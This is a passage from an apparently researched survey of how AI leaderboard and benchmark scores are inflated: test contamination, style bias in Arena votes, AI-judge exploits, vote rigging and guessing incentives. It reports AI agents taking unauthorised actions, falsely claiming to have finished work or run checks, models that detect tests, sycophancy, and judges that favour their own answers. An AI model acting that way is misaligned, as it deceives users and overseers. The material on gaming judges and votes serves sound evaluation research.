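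Zhang and colleagues checked whether the extra training itself creates the agreement by making the models more alike. They used a measure that involves no extra training: how well each model predicts ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' release. Among base models, the ranking by this measure had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after equal training. Among models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. The result for base models suggests that the differences seen after equal training already existed before it. But large models are better both at predicting text and at most tests, so size may explain much of this result too.

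### Objections to equal training

The most obvious objection is the computing time required. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to train their 56 models and only about 400 to test them. Zhang and colleagues reply that organisers could run fewer benchmarks, since the ranking on one benchmark predicts the rankings on others better after equal training. That saving looks doubtful for the closest competitors, given the figures for models of similar size.

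Many newer benchmarks also have no training questions, so an organiser would have to write or collect them. Zhang and colleagues blame companies that don't let outsiders train their models, which may be fair, but it doesn't help an organiser who wants to rank those models. Both experiments used only models that anyone can download, none with more than 70 billion parameters.

Equal training measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which they recommend reporting beside the ordinary scores. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own documents may care most about potential.

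The method has another gap, because the shared training material evens out practice but doesn't contain the test items. A developer whose model had memorised those items would probably keep most of the advantage, though neither team tested this. Equal training could still reduce the motive for practising, as the theory of Chen and colleagues predicts, but an organiser would also need secret or fresh items.

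### How often developers do it

Experiments in which researchers train models for a suite's tests show how much such training can raise scores. They don't show how often developers train models this way, because the researchers did the training themselves.

Training on the test task was common by 2024, and developers disclosed it in their own reports. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the makers of Qwen 1.5, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo had included instruction data in the main training. The makers of StableLM 2 had rewritten some training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta had chosen the mix of training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly based on benchmark results.

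Developers don't announce that they trained on test items, so the evidence has to come from the models' behavior. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares two recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on familiar benchmark tasks and on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Their scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points on the changed versions. Some of that drop could have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. The paper also reports that some base models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. This is much stronger evidence that test items were in the training data, but it doesn't show whether anyone put them there on purpose.

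## Experiments on what moves a ranking built on preferences

By 2024 people were asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena while Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low. *Does style matter?* (2024), by the LMSYS researchers who ran the site, tested whether voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. It introduced style control, which estimates how the models would rank if their answers were alike in length and formatting.

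### Holding style equal

Style control adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each *z* measures how much more of a feature model *i*'s answer has than model *j*'s, and each γ measures how much voters care about that feature. For length, *z* starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 words than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalised the features, which ordinarily means dividing each by its standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers.

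The calculation estimates the γs and the models' strengths from the same votes. It can separate the two because the length of a model's answers varies. If a model beats the same rivals more often when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes the extra wins to length.

LMSYS estimated a γ of 0.249 for length. Suppose model A's answers are always one unit longer than model B's and the two use the same formatting. If the models are equally strong, A wins 56% of the votes. The table shows A's lead in Arena points for three possible results.

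| A's share of the votes | A's lead without style control | A's lead with style control |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −43 |
| 56% | 43 | 0 |
| 64% | 100 | 57 |

A typical difference in length was therefore worth 43 points, while only 26 points separated first place from tenth in the Arena ranking of November 2026 shown earlier. The γ was only 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text, so a typical difference in any of these was worth three to five points. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the γ for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient for lists absorbed part of the effect of length.

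The correction moved some models a long way.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Models that the votes can't separate share a rank, so four of these models started in sixth place. The two small models fell behind most of the large ones, and the Claude models rose, much as the sceptics had expected. Llama 3.1 405B kept the same overall rank, although LMSYS announced that it had risen substantially. On a subset of hard prompts, it rose only from fourth to third, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second into a tie for first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh.

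Style control began as an optional view and had become the usual one by August 2025. That month, Arena switched its new ranking of search-assisted models back to the formula without style control because style affected those votes differently. In late October 2026, the tracking site LLM Reference listed style control as the default for the text ranking. Outsiders can check the calculation using the code in *Arena-Rank*, a free software package LMArena released in December 2025.

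### What the correction gets wrong

Style control relies on observational data, and LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with quality. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning gives a longer answer and is more likely to be right. If half of the effect of length came from such real improvements, style control would deduct about 22 points too many from a model whose answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals'. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials. Such trials could settle much of this question by showing voters the same content at different lengths.

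A single γ is also an average over all voters and prompts, even though some people want a full explanation and others want one line of code. On prompts where nobody cares about length, a model that answers one unit shorter than an equally good rival still wins half the votes, but the formula puts it 43 points ahead. A developer who knows this could train a model to be brief on those prompts, which would be another way to game the ranking, although users might welcome the shorter answers.

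Voters' preference for longer answers has persisted. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) estimated a γ of 0.238 for length, almost the same as in 2024, although the models had changed considerably. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found that the effects of style were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. A developer who learned what voters liked in 2024 would therefore still have found that knowledge useful a year later.

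The website's design also affects scores, so a developer may gain or lose places for reasons unrelated to its models. In May 2025 LMArena introduced a design that lets visitors continue a conversation after voting. Two new models then take over, and both usually receive the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 70% of votes were the first in their session. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less when the previous answer had come from another Gemini model.

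Waiting time may matter too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival preference leaderboard that corrects for how long an answer took to load, as well as for length and formatting.

### Tone and flattery

For its 2025 analysis, LMArena added tone and the number of emojis to the style control formula, which had not covered tone in 2024. LMArena used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive.

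Emojis had almost no effect (γ = −0.004). A very positive tone helped a little (γ = 0.029), and a neutral tone hurt by about as much. The advantage of a positive tone looks larger in the raw results, where very positive answers won 64% of their comparisons with neutral ones and 78% with negative ones. But these percentages are not adjusted for length, formatting or the strength of the models, and the small γs suggest that differences in these factors explain most of the advantage.

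Correcting for tone and style together still changed the ranking. According to Arena, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, whose answers were more subdued, rose. LMArena said Meta had "customized" that version of Maverick for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Flattery is harder to measure than cheerfulness. A model can calmly tell a user that a bad business plan is sound. LMArena's classifier would probably miss this, because its instructions were to ignore the user's messages, and flattery often means agreeing with what the user said.

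LMArena's tone scale is also a poor guide to flattery because it puts honest correction in the same category as anger and sarcasm. In one of LMArena's published examples of a very negative tone, a user asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the model replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense.

Better evidence that users' approval can encourage flattery comes from outside the leaderboards. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had unintentionally made the model excessively agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update combined several changes, so the case doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

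### Votes and facts

Voters may also prefer a wrong answer, particularly if they asked because they didn't know the right one. In July 2026 Arena examined how often voters preferred the more accurate answer. It sampled about 130,000 comparisons from its text ranking and 40,000 from its search ranking, and extracted more than two million factual claims that could be checked on the web. AI agents with search tools then estimated the probability that each claim was true.

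About 87% of the claims in the text conversations were true. Models that did well in votes tended to be only slightly more accurate, and Arena called the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is little help in predicting the other. Nearly every developer's models had risen in voters' ratings over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series.

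This compares whole models, so it doesn't establish that voters choose the less accurate of two answers. Arena suggests one way the measures could diverge. A long answer full of facts looks thorough and wins votes, but each additional fact is another chance to be wrong, whereas a refusal contains no errors but is useless.

Arena used the results to build an optional ranking in which accuracy has a weight of 25%. For a table of only two models, its formula amounts to a weighted average:

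$$p = 0.75\,p_{\text{votes}} + 0.25\,p_{\text{facts}}$$

Here *p*<sub>votes</sub> is the share of votes a model wins, *p*<sub>facts</sub> is the share of accuracy comparisons it wins, and *p* is the share that determines its score. A model that wins 60% of the votes and 40% of the accuracy comparisons has a *p* of 55%, which cuts its lead from 70 points to 35.

Arena's claim that inaccurate models would be "essentially unable" to top this ranking is true only when the vote is close. A 47% share on accuracy is enough to cancel the lead of a model that wins 51% of the votes, but if the model wins 60%, its share on accuracy would have to fall to 20%.

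The new measure has its own weakness, because it averages over all the claims in an answer. An answer with one true and one false claim scores about 50%. Adding eight true but trivial claims raises the score to 90%, although the false claim remains and may be the one that matters. A developer who trained for this ranking could therefore gain by padding answers with safe facts. The 75% weight on votes would discourage this only if voters disliked the padding, and they have so far tended to like long answers.

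### Training on Arena data

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training for voters' tastes. They raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Chatbot Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little or no gain on MMLU. They concluded that access to Chatbot Arena data lets developers overfit to the platform.

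Arena objected that the result is not evidence about Chatbot Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes. The number of prompts is large enough for this comparison. With 500 prompts, chance would rarely change the difference between two win rates by more than about six percentage points, and the difference here was 26 points.

The use of an AI judge is a stronger objection, because the training may have taught the model what the judge likes, and people may like something else. However, the organisers had recommended ArenaHard to developers who wanted to know how a model might do on Chatbot Arena. In a description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, they say its results had the highest correlation with Chatbot Arena among popular benchmarks of its kind. That correlation comes from ordinary models, though, and could be weaker for a model trained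 specifically on Arena data.

The flat MMLU score is also limited evidence of overfitting, because people go to Chatbot Arena for help with writing, coding and everyday questions, and a model could become much more useful for these without learning to answer more exam questions. To tell whether the model's answers had improved or only become more pleasing, the researchers would have needed to test it on prompts like those in the Arena and check the answers for correctness.

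Arena's own research has since weakened its objection. Arena (2026) reported in October that it had trained image generators on five million of its votes, combined with explicit rules for judging images. One, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live, human-voted ranking of image generators. Another, Ideogram 4, passed every publicly listed open-source model. The result suggests that training on Arena's votes can raise a model's rank with real voters, though the written rules may have contributed, the images may simply have become better, and the same may not hold for text.

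### When an AI model does the judging

ArenaHard is one of several leaderboards that use a language model as the judge instead of human voters. Such a judge is cheap and fast, but developers can exploit its mistakes. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a "null model" that gave every prompt the same answer, which they had designed to confuse the judge. Its win rate was 83.0% on ArenaHard and 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular leaderboard that also uses an AI judge, even after that leaderboard's correction for answer length.

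A human voter would have rejected the null model at a glance, as would anyone who read its answers before publishing the ranking. A developer is more likely to use a trick that a quick read wouldn't reveal, such as a style that the judge overrates. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared AI judges' preferences with more concrete measures of model quality and found no correlation.

AI judges also favour their own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that they choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. With a bias of that size, a model whose answers people chose 40% of the time would choose them itself 68% of the time. A company whose model serves as the judge would then have an unearned advantage.

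Automatic judging nevertheless has a growing role on Arena. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the company has offered AutoEvals since July 2026. These rank models using reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward models learned from millions of votes, so they should reflect voters' tastes better than a general-purpose judge. But they are also likely to have learned voters' preference for longer answers, and a program is easier to test against repeatedly than a crowd of visitors.

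### How few votes decide a rank

Someone who can influence the votes doesn't need to please anyone. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough idea of how many false votes it would take. Suppose a model has *n* genuine votes, half of them wins, and someone adds *k* false wins against similar opponents. As long as *k* is small compared with *n*, the model's score rises by about

$$347 \times \frac{k}{n}$$

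points. False votes equal to 1% of the genuine ones therefore add about 3.5 points.

In November 2026 the runner-up in Arena's text ranking had 27,193 votes and was seven points behind the leader. About 550 false wins would have closed the gap. A new model with only 4,262 votes, the number the leader had at the time, could gain seven points from 86 false wins. These figures assume that every false vote involves the favoured model and that no filter removes any. Visitors can't choose which models appear, so a manipulator would have to take part in many more comparisons.

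In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues ran simulations that added dishonest votes to about 1.7 million real historical votes. A few hundred dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's rank. Dishonest votes on comparisons between two other models also helped, because the ranking formula calculates all the scores together.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that an attacker could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes. They also found that software could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time, so hiding the models' names offers limited protection. They tested the attack on an offline copy of the platform and worked with its developers on defences.

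Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), they found that deleting 0.003% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset could put a different model first. They searched for the most influential votes, so deleting the same number at random would rarely matter. When two models are practically tied, almost any change can reverse their order, and the published margins of error already show that such an order is unreliable. The result is a good reason to distrust the difference between first and second place, but it doesn't suggest that a weak model could reach the top so easily.

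Arena has since strengthened its defences. In July 2025 it improved its filters for repeated prompts, which remove around 10% of votes, and for attempts to identify a model, which remove less than 4%. In September 2025 it began to discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the models' names appear don't count towards the ranking.

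In January 2026 Arena applied its filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, because filtering out a large amount of crude manipulation would probably have changed them noticeably. It is weaker evidence against careful manipulation, since those votes would pass the filters both before and after. The simulations show that manipulation was feasible, but they contain no evidence that any company has done it.

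### Measures that don't depend on votes

Voters can judge only what they see. An AI agent, which uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task over many steps, may delete the wrong file or skip a test and still deliver a result that looks finished. In June 2026 Arena opened Agent Arena, a ranking of agents based on what happens during real tasks. Among other things, Arena records whether users download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again.

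Some of these measures rewarded the wrong behaviour. The score for steerability, which is how well an agent responds to correction, originally counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that got everything right the first time earned nothing. The score for recovering from failed commands had a similar flaw. A developer could have raised either score by training an agent to fail in small ways and then recover. Arena changed both rules in autumn 2026 so that avoiding errors also counts.

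On 8 October 2026 Arena added the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models on 90,000 real agent sessions. It looks for three kinds of failure:

- unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission
- false attribution, in which the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source
- deceptive completion, in which it claims to have finished work or run checks that it hasn't

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even the best models sometimes failed with serious consequences.

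Arena argued for the index on the grounds that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Sessions where people do their own work should be harder to recognise as tests. They also contain the failures that votes are most likely to miss, since a user who believes a false report of success is likely to be satisfied.

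But real sessions are harder to compare. People may give riskier jobs to the models they trust most, which gives those models more opportunities to do damage. A developer could also reduce unauthorised actions by making an agent ask permission at every step, which would make it tiresome to use. Arena's other agent scores might reveal that, so the Alignment Index is more informative alongside them. Arena is still changing these scores. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) records that on 18 November 2026 Arena reorganised its agent benchmarks into six indexes and dropped a measure of tool hallucination.

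## Observation of fresh tests and of agreement among benchmarks

Researchers can check how inflated the scores on a real benchmark are by writing a new test with the same procedure as the original and comparing the two sets of scores. They have mostly done this for single benchmarks. The results set a baseline for suites, because a suite has less to improve on if single-benchmark scores are only slightly inflated.

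### Writing the test again

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that image-recognition programs sort into categories. By 2019, researchers had been tuning their programs against the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period as ImageNet's, and paid workers to check them under the original instructions. They also built a new test for CIFAR-10, which uses smaller images.

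The drop in a program's accuracy from the old test to the new one has three parts:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - A) + (A - A') + (A' - A_{\text{new}})$$

*A* is the program's true accuracy on all images of the old kind, and *A*′ is its true accuracy on all images of the new kind. The first bracket is overfitting, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two kinds of image, and the third is chance variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, this variation is about one percentage point at most.

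Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the programs barely changed. The best program on the old ImageNet test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Overfitting should have made newer programs' gains shrink on the new images, because those programs had more opportunity to overfit. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level.

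The growing gains are weaker evidence than the stable order, because newer models already made so few errors on the old test. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% on the old test to 4.5% on the new one, while an older model's about doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%.

Kaggle contests allow a similar check without a rewritten test. Kaggle splits each contest's test items into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests. The scores agreed closely in all but one of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, and that contest's split was not random. Two more contests had large gaps among the top tenth of submissions. One had only 90 public items, and the other's data came from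 seven people. In the other contests, the gaps were typically below one percentage point.

A finer statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. But it assumes that submissions are unrelated, and with a large test set it detects differences too small to matter.

These results seem to conflict with the theory of repeated testing, in which the worst-case error can grow like the square root of *k*/*n* for *k* submissions and *n* items. One speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items, which gives a square root of 2.8. No error can exceed 1, so the theory gives no guarantee here. Yet the contest's top submissions scored about one point higher on the private items than on the public ones.

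The worst case does not contradict these results, because it requires thousands of unrelated guesses and real models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Kaggle competitors also had a good reason not to overfit, since the private score decided the contest, whereas a developer who publishes a score on an ordinary benchmark faces no second test.

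The 2019 findings are also reassuring about only one danger, since the programs studied had been tuned through repeated scoring. They don't address the danger that a language model may have seen the test questions and answers during training.

### Fresh tests for language models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, forming a test called GSM1k. They matched GSM8K's number of solution steps and size of answers, and kept the new problems private.

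Three checks indicated that the new problems were no harder than the old ones from GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Models scored as much as eight points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised those problems.

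Overfitted models could still solve new arithmetic problems. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral kept the original test out of that model's training data alone. Zhang, Da and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen some of the answers. If so, leaked answers distort weaker models' scores most.

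Later studies have mostly altered old questions instead of writing new ones, which takes less work but makes the results harder to interpret. GSM-Symbolic, for example, changes the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems to make 50 variants of each, and reports lower scores on the variants across 25 models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of those models and allowed for the fact that variants of the same problem are not independent. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

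The choice of variants can affect results more than the choice of model. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tests models on reworded versions of GSM8K. Grok 3's accuracy fell by 1.1% with no filter on the new questions and by 14.0% with the strictest filter, while GPT-4.1's fell by 2.8% and 12.2%, respectively.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing benchmark questions changed models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. Recht and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classification.

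*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether four base models would recite benchmark items that were not in their prompts. It gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Another test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out its complete question and reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval (a set of programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. The paper then rescored all four models on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

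| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. It is deliberately harsh, because it removes credit for recited problems that a model could also have solved. If ERNIE could have earned about 70% of the lost credit by solving the problems, it would still be first.

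If the average weights all benchmarks equally, HumanEval, OpenBookQA and GSM8K account for about three quarters of ERNIE's loss. Leaks on these three benchmarks therefore raised ERNIE's average by up to 13 points, more than twice its lead, even though the average covered 20 benchmarks.

However, these tests are old, and developers now rarely report their scores on them. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected results from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only ten models had a score for GSM8K and four for HumanEval, compared with 56 for Humanity's Last Exam, a newer and much harder test.

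Newer tests may be leaking too. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents tasks on a computer's command line and checks the results with hidden tests. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that appeared only in those hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one. In a separate probe, the model was asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, and it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model could know conventional vocal ranges from any harmony textbook, so that example proves little by itself. The increase between the two models is stronger evidence of leakage.

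The reassuring findings of 2019 still seem to hold for repeated testing, and most models keep their relative ranking when the questions change. The findings don't extend to a model that has learned the answers.

### How many things a suite measures

A suite protects against a bad benchmark only if its other benchmarks provide separate information. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate how much they provide by breaking the differences between models' scores into uncorrelated components. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of those components, the effective number of signals is

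$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

Take two tests whose scores vary equally and have correlation *r*. The components have variances 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, so the formula gives 2/(1 + *r*²). Unrelated tests count as two signals, tests with a correlation of 0.5 as 1.6, and tests with a correlation of 0.96 as 1.04. With *m* such tests, all equally correlated, the number is

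$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r^2}$$

If *r* is 0.71, six tests provide about 1.7 signals, and no number of further tests would provide more than two.

Sha and Zhao applied the method to 4,576 models on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, and found 1.7 effective signals. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro had a rank correlation of 0.96, and dropping MMLU-Pro hardly changed the number of effective signals. The most distinctive benchmark was IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

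Despite so much overlap, first place depended on how the benchmarks were weighted. Giving the six benchmarks random weights put a different model first in 38% of trials, or in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. The overall leader ranked only 441st on the MATH benchmark.

A benchmark can cover many topics but measure few distinct things. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects but provides only 1.1 effective signals. A leaderboard for function calling, in which a model operates other software, lists 20 categories and provides 1.5. BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks with a single label, has a raw figure of 29. Sha and Zhao warn that the formula behind these figures overstates the true number. Further checks reduced BigCodeBench's figure to eight or nine signals, of which only two or three were reliably reproducible.

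The effective number also depends on which models are in the table. The correlation between MATH and MuSR scores was about 0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a selection of 188 mostly well-known models. Large models beat tiny ones at nearly everything, which hides the differences between models of similar strength. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the effective number was 1.4 among fairly strong models and about 2.5 among the strongest. A suite may therefore distinguish the top models better than its overall effective number suggests.

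Overlap between benchmarks has drawbacks, but it can help an organiser detect cheating. Scores on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard normally agree closely, but training on MMLU-Pro's items doesn't teach a model the answers to BIG-Bench Hard. A model that did far better on one than the other would therefore stand out, just as it would if it did far better on a test than on a rewritten version of it. The check fails if the same trick raises both scores.

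Extra benchmarks can also add information even when they overlap. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. They ranked the models using either ten well-known benchmarks or all the eligible ones, and checked how well each ranking predicted results on benchmarks they had set aside. In the larger of two comparisons, the wider pool raised the rank correlation from 0.765 to 0.802, a statistically significant gain but a small one for so much more testing. The gain shrank to 0.024 and was no longer significant when they excluded 38 benchmarks on which developers had used inconsistent settings.

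A wider pool of benchmarks gives extra influence to any skill that many of them test. To measure this, Lin and Lin added four extra copies of one benchmark at a time. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking, although nothing new had been measured. A rule that gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions cut the average to 0.63 places.

That rule backfired slightly when only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, because the original benchmark lost weight even for models that had no such scores to make up for it. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks reported for it, solved the problem. But weighting can't recover the scores that developers choose not to report.

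Benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for 70,000 items from more than 20 suites. When they searched for tasks that involve writing a Python function, a language model judged 87% of the results relevant, compared with 10% for the programming language Go. A high "coding" score may therefore be weak evidence of a model's ability to write Go.

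Diddee and colleagues also ranked eight models on established tests and on other items about the same subject. Some rankings agreed, while others reversed. Models that came top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could come almost last at choosing the best continuation of a text on the subject. Different formats and marking schemes explain some of this, so neither ranking was necessarily wrong.

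### General ability or common practice

Benchmarks may correlate highly because some models are better than others at almost everything, in which case a suite needs only a few tests. Alternatively, some developers may have trained their models more heavily for the kinds of question that most benchmarks include.

Larger models usually do better on tests of every kind, which supports the first explanation. The experiment in which researchers gave 61 models equal training before each test also supports it. If benchmarks agreed mainly because of uneven practice, equal practice should have made them agree less, but they agreed more.

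The multiple-choice experiments support the second, because the same practice questions raised scores on several benchmarks at once. If only some models in a table have had such practice, that alone would make those benchmarks correlate. It may also help explain why results across MMLU-Pro's subjects, which all share one format, agree so closely.

General ability is probably the larger factor in a table that mixes tiny and very large models. Among close competitors, which differ less in size, common practice could matter much more. The correlations alone can't separate the two effects, but changing a test's format while keeping its questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, can help.

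### A shared reward for guessing

A weakness of many benchmarks is that they give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. On the other 40, the first model answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets ten right. The second scores 70% and the first 60%, even though the second also gave 30 wrong answers with apparent confidence.

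In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models continue to invent facts partly because evaluations reward guessing. When a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Of the ten widely used evaluations they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks conversations on a scale from 1 to 10 and might give some credit, but Kalai and colleagues suspect that an admission of ignorance could score below a passable answer with invented facts.

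The ten include all six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and all five scenarios in HELM Capabilities. Averaging over such a suite therefore doesn't reduce the reward for guessing.

Adding a single test of honesty wouldn't help much either. If an organiser added one benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer to a suite of nine that don't, the guessing model in the example above would score 40 on it and the honest model 60. The guessing model would still lead by seven points on the mean of all ten. Averaging over many benchmarks is supposed to limit the effect of gaming any one of them, but here it also weakens the penalty for guessing.

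Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the marking of the main benchmarks. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point if *t* is 0.5 and nine points if *t* is 0.9.

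The survey shows what benchmarks reward, but not how much of models' fabrication comes from optimizing for those rewards. The same paper argues that models would make some of these errors after their initial training even without those rewards. If every model guesses equally often, guessing inflates their scores without changing their order much. It distorts a ranking when only some developers train their models to admit uncertainty.

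### The rise and retirement of the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face opened the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Its first version included MMLU and GSM8K, whose answers were public. Zhang, Da and colleagues tested some lesser-known models near the top of the leaderboard on GSM1k, and many did substantially worse than on GSM8K. They took this as evidence that the developers had mainly gamed the benchmark.

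In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the whole suite. It said that the old benchmarks had become too easy, that some newer models showed signs of contamination, and that some benchmarks contained errors. The replacements were harder, and the new scoring set the score expected from random guessing to zero. But the adjustment applied to a model's total score on each benchmark, so a model that guessed still did better than one that left the same questions blank.

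Harder questions with less public exposure were a sensible response to leaks, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such questions did less to address models' practice with the test format.

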